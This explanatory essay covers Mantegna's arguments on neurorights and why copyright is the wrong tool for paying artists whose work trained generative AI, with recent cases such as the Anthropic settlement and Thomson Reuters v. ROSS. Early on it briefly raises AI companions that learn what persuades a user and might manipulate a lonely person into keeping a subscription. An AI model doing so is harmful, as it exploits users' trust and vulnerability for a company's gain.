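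Consumer devices that record brain activity have made Mantegna's 2022 remarks more relevant. Sidorenko-Bautista (2026) describes a shift from an internet of things to an "internet of bodies", in which AI helps decode neural signals. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Lawyers still disagree about whether new rights are needed, a dispute Miranda Gonçalves (2025) examines. Mantegna accepts human rights as a starting point but says they lack the concrete tools of data protection law.

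AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, don't need sensors to learn how users feel, because users tell them in conversation. Her argument about involuntary data is therefore weaker here. Her question to WIRED about how people can be sure they are not being manipulated is more pressing, since a companion can learn what persuades a particular person and use it. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. But it may be hard to prove that a companion violated the ban by talking a lonely user out of canceling a subscription.

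## Why does she think copyright is the wrong tool for generative AI?

Mantegna believes that AI companies took artists' work unethically and that artists should be paid for it. But she does not want to use copyright to get them paid. She argues that much of the money would go to publishers, record labels and other companies that own the rights, and that stronger copyright would do damage far outside the arts.

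She first made the case in a 2022 book based on her master's research, usually spelled *ARTficial*, although one of her own footnotes has *ARTEficial*. According to WIPO, she wrote it for artists, streamers and other creators, and chose Spanish to add to Latin American writing on the subject. In April 2024 she published an English essay with a nearly identical title, *ARTificial*, in the Yale Law Journal Forum, which publishes the journal's shorter pieces.

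The essay is mostly about US law, where fair use allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Judges decide case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the use and whether it harms the market for the original. Argentina has no general fair use doctrine, only specific exceptions. Like much of continental Europe, it gives more weight to moral rights, which are an author's personal rights to be named and to protect the work's integrity.

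### Authors and owners

The person who makes a work is its author, but whoever holds the economic rights is its owner, and authors often sign those rights away. Mantegna borrows an analogy from Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow's book *Chokepoint Capitalism*, in which giving creators more copyright is like giving a bullied child more lunch money, because the bullies will take that too. She argues that in the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, the actors already had rights in their performances, and the problem was how their contracts divided the revenue.

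She thinks requiring consent would have the same result. If AI companies needed permission to train on a work, a studio could make that permission a condition of the job. Non-disclosure agreements already stop some people in the video game industry from putting their own work in a portfolio, and game translators have had to campaign to be credited.

Mantegna warned that people entitled to money from a class action may never claim it. The best test so far is the case that three authors brought in 2024 against Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement, or about $3,000 per book, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books. That is a good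 result, but the figure is for books, so it doesn't show how many authors will be paid.

Authors and publishers also have to agree on how to divide the money. Books in dispute miss the first round of payments, which the administrator expected to send in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. A court-appointed special master can settle the disagreements. In October the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the judge that the process was confusing, buggy and favored publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). These are allegations from a group that represents one side, but the dispute is the kind Mantegna expected.

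Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers' fees at roughly $101.5 million, or about 7% of the settlement fund. Mantegna is right that copyright does not guarantee that creators get the money, but the settlement is likely to pay many of them something.

### The litigation treadmill

Mantegna's essay cites an estimate that an average copyright case in a US federal court costs $278,000 through appeal, while full-time authors earned an average of $17,500 from writing in 2015. An artist who won would then have to find her work in the next company's model and sue again, a cycle Mantegna calls a "litigation treadmill".

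The Anthropic case is one of dozens that copyright owners have brought, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), and the settlement resolves claims against only one company. But most of the authors in the case never had to hire a lawyer, because three of them sued on behalf of the rest. The treadmill better describes what awaits illustrators. Their pictures may be scattered over hundreds of websites rather than listed in a catalog, as a pirate library's titles are, and many of them never register their copyrights, which in the United States limits the damages they can win.

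She also predicted that developers would find ways around any verdict. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was legal but that acquiring them from pirate sites was not. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. A company can therefore comply by buying one copy of each book, which would earn the author the royalty on one sale.

### Is training copying?

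Some artists who sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, called the generator a "21st-century collage tool". Mantegna thinks this description is wrong. During training, a developer adds noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it. The model also learns which words go with which visual features. When someone types a request, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the words appears. Mantegna argues that the model keeps mathematical information about images, which may not meet the legal definition of a copy.

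She adds that LAION-5B, the dataset Stable Diffusion's developers used for training, holds web addresses rather than pictures. That point is weak, because a developer still has to download the pictures to train on them. Alsup, for one, found that the copies Anthropic made for training were fair use, not that it had made none.

It is harder to say whether the finished model contains copies, and two European courts gave different answers in November 2025. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, a Munich court held that a model had memorized song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics, whose rights the German music society manages, in response to simple prompts. The High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training for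 lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain, which fits Mantegna's warning that national borders limit what artists can sue for. OpenAI said it would appeal, and Getty got permission to appeal. It is unclear whether a higher court has ruled in either case.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because a model can memorize a few famous lyrics without storing most of its training data. Mantegna's technical argument holds for a typical training picture, but not for one the model has memorized.

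She suggested that courts might find training to be fair use, as they did when Google scanned whole libraries to make them searchable for Google Books. Alsup's ruling was in line with her suggestion. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case but said that training without permission would often be illegal, because a flood of AI-generated books could ruin the market for human ones. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report, which concluded that some training is fair use, but that using vast numbers of works commercially to make competing content is not, especially if companies obtained the works illegally.

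The first ruling from a US appeals court, on September 29, 2026, went against the AI company, a startup called ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had drawn many of their questions from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A headnote is a short summary of a point of law in a judge's opinion. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

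ROSS's system was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. The decision also binds courts in just a few eastern states, not in California or New York, where many of the large AI cases are. Still, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the reasoning threatens generative AI companies too. Mantegna's 2024 description of the law as uncertain is still accurate.

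### Dividing the money among 5.85 billion pictures

One of Mantegna's arguments is about scale. The LAION-5B dataset has 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, nearly as many as there were people on Earth in 1999. If every picture in the dataset gave rise to a claim on every image that Stable Diffusion makes, she writes, it would be as if everyone alive that year owned a share of each image. She calls this "subatomic-level copyright". Some pictures surely influence a given output more than others, but she thinks measuring how much would be nearly impossible.

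If an AI company split $1 billion equally among the pairs, each picture would earn about 17 cents, and an illustrator with a thousand pictures in the set would get $171. (The $1 billion is an illustration and does not come from her essay.) Paying the Anthropic rate of $3,000 for each picture would cost more than $17 trillion.

But the equal split wouldn't require tracing any influence. Anthropic's settlement works roughly this way, paying a similar amount for every book, whatever Claude learned from it. Mantegna calls redistribution through copyright "infeasible" in her heading for this part of the essay. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that payments for scraped pictures would be feasible but tiny.

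### What it would cost everyone else

Mantegna's argument from society's perspective starts with the people who label data and filter disturbing material for AI companies, including workers in Kenya paid less than $2 an hour. Models depend on their work as much as on novels, but only the novelists would be paid under copyright. She calls this "unfair stratification". This is a good reason to pay data workers better but a weak argument against copyright, since labor law could raise their wages whether or not novelists are paid.

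She is more persuasive about what she calls "copyright poisoning". If a studio puts one AI-generated character or cloned voice into a video game and it turns out to infringe someone's rights, the studio may be unable to release the game. Human artists also suffer if they have to prove they did not use AI. In the extreme case, a law meant to encourage creative work makes it too risky to publish any, which Mantegna calls "ouroboros copyright", after the snake that eats its own tail. The game industry has since become less cautious. Her example of a cautious company was Valve, whose store Steam reportedly blocked games with AI content in 2023. Valve began accepting most of them in January 2024, as long as developers disclosed the AI.

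Legal risk also favors rich companies. Microsoft and OpenAI can promise to cover their customers' copyright costs, but a startup can't. Later events support her view. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion, while ROSS had closed by early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes.

Mantegna worries that restricting the collection of training data would revive old disputes over web scraping, the automatic copying of public web pages, which search engines depend on. She cites *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which an appeals court found that scraping public pages probably did not break an anti-hacking law. A copyright rule about AI training would not affect that decision, and legislators could exempt search engines, so the rule would endanger scraping only if it were carelessly written.

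She also expects developers to avoid license fees by training on cheaper, worse data, which would make their models more biased. Alsup's ruling weakens this argument, because a secondhand book costs a few dollars. The argument would matter more if courts required a license for each work.

Her fear for fair use has partly come true. Judges follow precedent, so a ruling against an AI company can later hurt a teacher or a critic. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) describes the ROSS decision as "a disservice to fair use". The group also believes the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to a text when its idea can be expressed in very few ways. If the group is right, people who summarize the law for other purposes may have less freedom too.

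### Source indifference and the Mona Lisa

In her 2022 book, Mantegna proposed a principle of "source indifference," under which the law should not treat human and AI works differently if people cannot tell which is which. She derives it from a 1903 US Supreme Court opinion in which Oliver Wendell Holmes warned judges against deciding the worth of pictures.

In a May 2022 experiment, after testing DALL·E 2, Mantegna asked image generators for the Mona Lisa, limiting her own contribution to the words "in the style of" and an artist, style or situation. She judged the pictures by the criteria of creativity scholar Margaret Boden, who holds that a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable. Mantegna found some of the results fascinating but conceded that their appeal might come from the artists she had named.

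The experiment was informal. Mantegna wrote the prompts and judged the results herself, and she did not ask anyone to try to tell the pictures from human work, though source indifference depends on whether people can. Another problem with the principle is that copyright law already depends on where a work came from. If two poets independently write the same poem, each owns a copyright, but if one copied the other, the copier infringes.

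Courts and officials have so far rejected the idea that an AI system can be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as the author, but a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The Copyright Office had reported in January 2025 that people can own what they contribute to an AI-assisted work, but that prompts alone are not enough. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, in its editorial *Inteligencia artificial y creación intelectual*, expected most other countries to adopt similar rules. Núñez Rocha (2025) compared American and Chinese cases in *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de autor. Apuntes sobre la generación de contenidos* and also concluded that generative systems lack the personal imprint of an author.

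Mantegna also warned that if AI output got copyright, companies could fill the world with protected pictures, and human artists might find their new work too similar to one of them. The American rule requiring a human author helps with this, because a picture that an AI makes without enough human input belongs to nobody. Source indifference would make the problem worse unless lawmakers took AI out of copyright altogether, the option she prefers.

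### The artists who want their rights enforced

Santiago Caruso, an Argentine illustrator, found his name on a list of artists whose styles people could request from image generators. In *Autoría y Autoencoders*, Caruso (2023) counted more than 1,800 uses of his name in Midjourney prompts and 4,000 on another site, NightCafe, in about six months. One user made over 100 images this way and offered them for sale. Caruso accuses the companies of "data laundering" because LAION gathered the pictures as a non-profit research group with money from Stability AI, which then used them commercially. He argues that Argentine law gives authors exclusive rights and requires others to ask for express permission.

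Mantegna would reply that copyright does not protect a style, so typing "in the style of Santiago Caruso" does not by itself infringe copyright. That doesn't answer his complaint about the use of the pictures in training. Her argument about intermediaries also fits him badly, because a freelance illustrator who has kept his rights has no record label to take the money.

The same is true of moral rights. Mutante's *Cual es el rollo de la IA* (2024) reports the view of the artists' group Arte Es Ética that image generators violate these rights by not crediting the artists whose work they learned from. Mantegna says that companies use contracts to get around moral rights, but a company that scrapes an artist's website has no contract with the artist. Her better reply is that nobody can work out whom to credit for a particular image. Even then, a developer could publish a list of the works it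 trained on. *El derecho de autor y el entrenamiento de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, Martínez Lima and D’Antonio's comparison of Italian and Argentine law, recommends more transparency and traceability.

In the United States, the Human Artistry Campaign, which includes artists' groups, the Authors Guild and the record industry's trade association, wants AI companies to negotiate licenses. Nearly 1,000 artists signed its newspaper advertisement in January 2026, which called generative AI theft. Hogg and Garcia (2026), in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, object that licensing would likely benefit large media companies with catalogs to license and technology companies rich enough to pay for them. Hogg and Garcia would rather enforce copyright against outputs that infringe, and create fast and fair ways to settle disputes.

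Mantegna's closest academic ally is Carys Craig, a Canadian copyright scholar. In *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2024), Craig argues that copyright will serve a few powerful companies and harm the vulnerable people it attracts. She identifies three mistakes that lead people into the trap: assuming that anything valuable must be someone's property, assuming that copying without permission is always wrong, and using the image of the starving artist to justify more copyright. Mantegna agrees with Craig's conclusion but spends more time on practical matters such as legal costs and contracts.

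### What would she do instead?

Mantegna offers no remedy in her essay. She mentions universal basic income, taxes, government incentives and culture funds, but leaves them to a later essay, and it is unclear whether she has published that one. She made her Salzburg proposals a month after the first essay, and their public summary gives no tax rate or rules for who would qualify.

This makes her comparison lopsided, because she sets the known faults of copyright against a policy without details. If officials divided a public fund of $1 billion by picture, it would still come to 17 cents each. A basic income avoids that because it doesn't depend on what anyone contributed, but everyone would receive it, so artists would get nothing extra for the work that AI companies took.

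Britain's Public Lending Right has some of what Mantegna wants. It pays authors from public money when libraries lend their books, and publishers get no share. It works because libraries can count loans. An AI fund would have no such count, so she would have to choose another rule, such as paying artists according to need or lost income.
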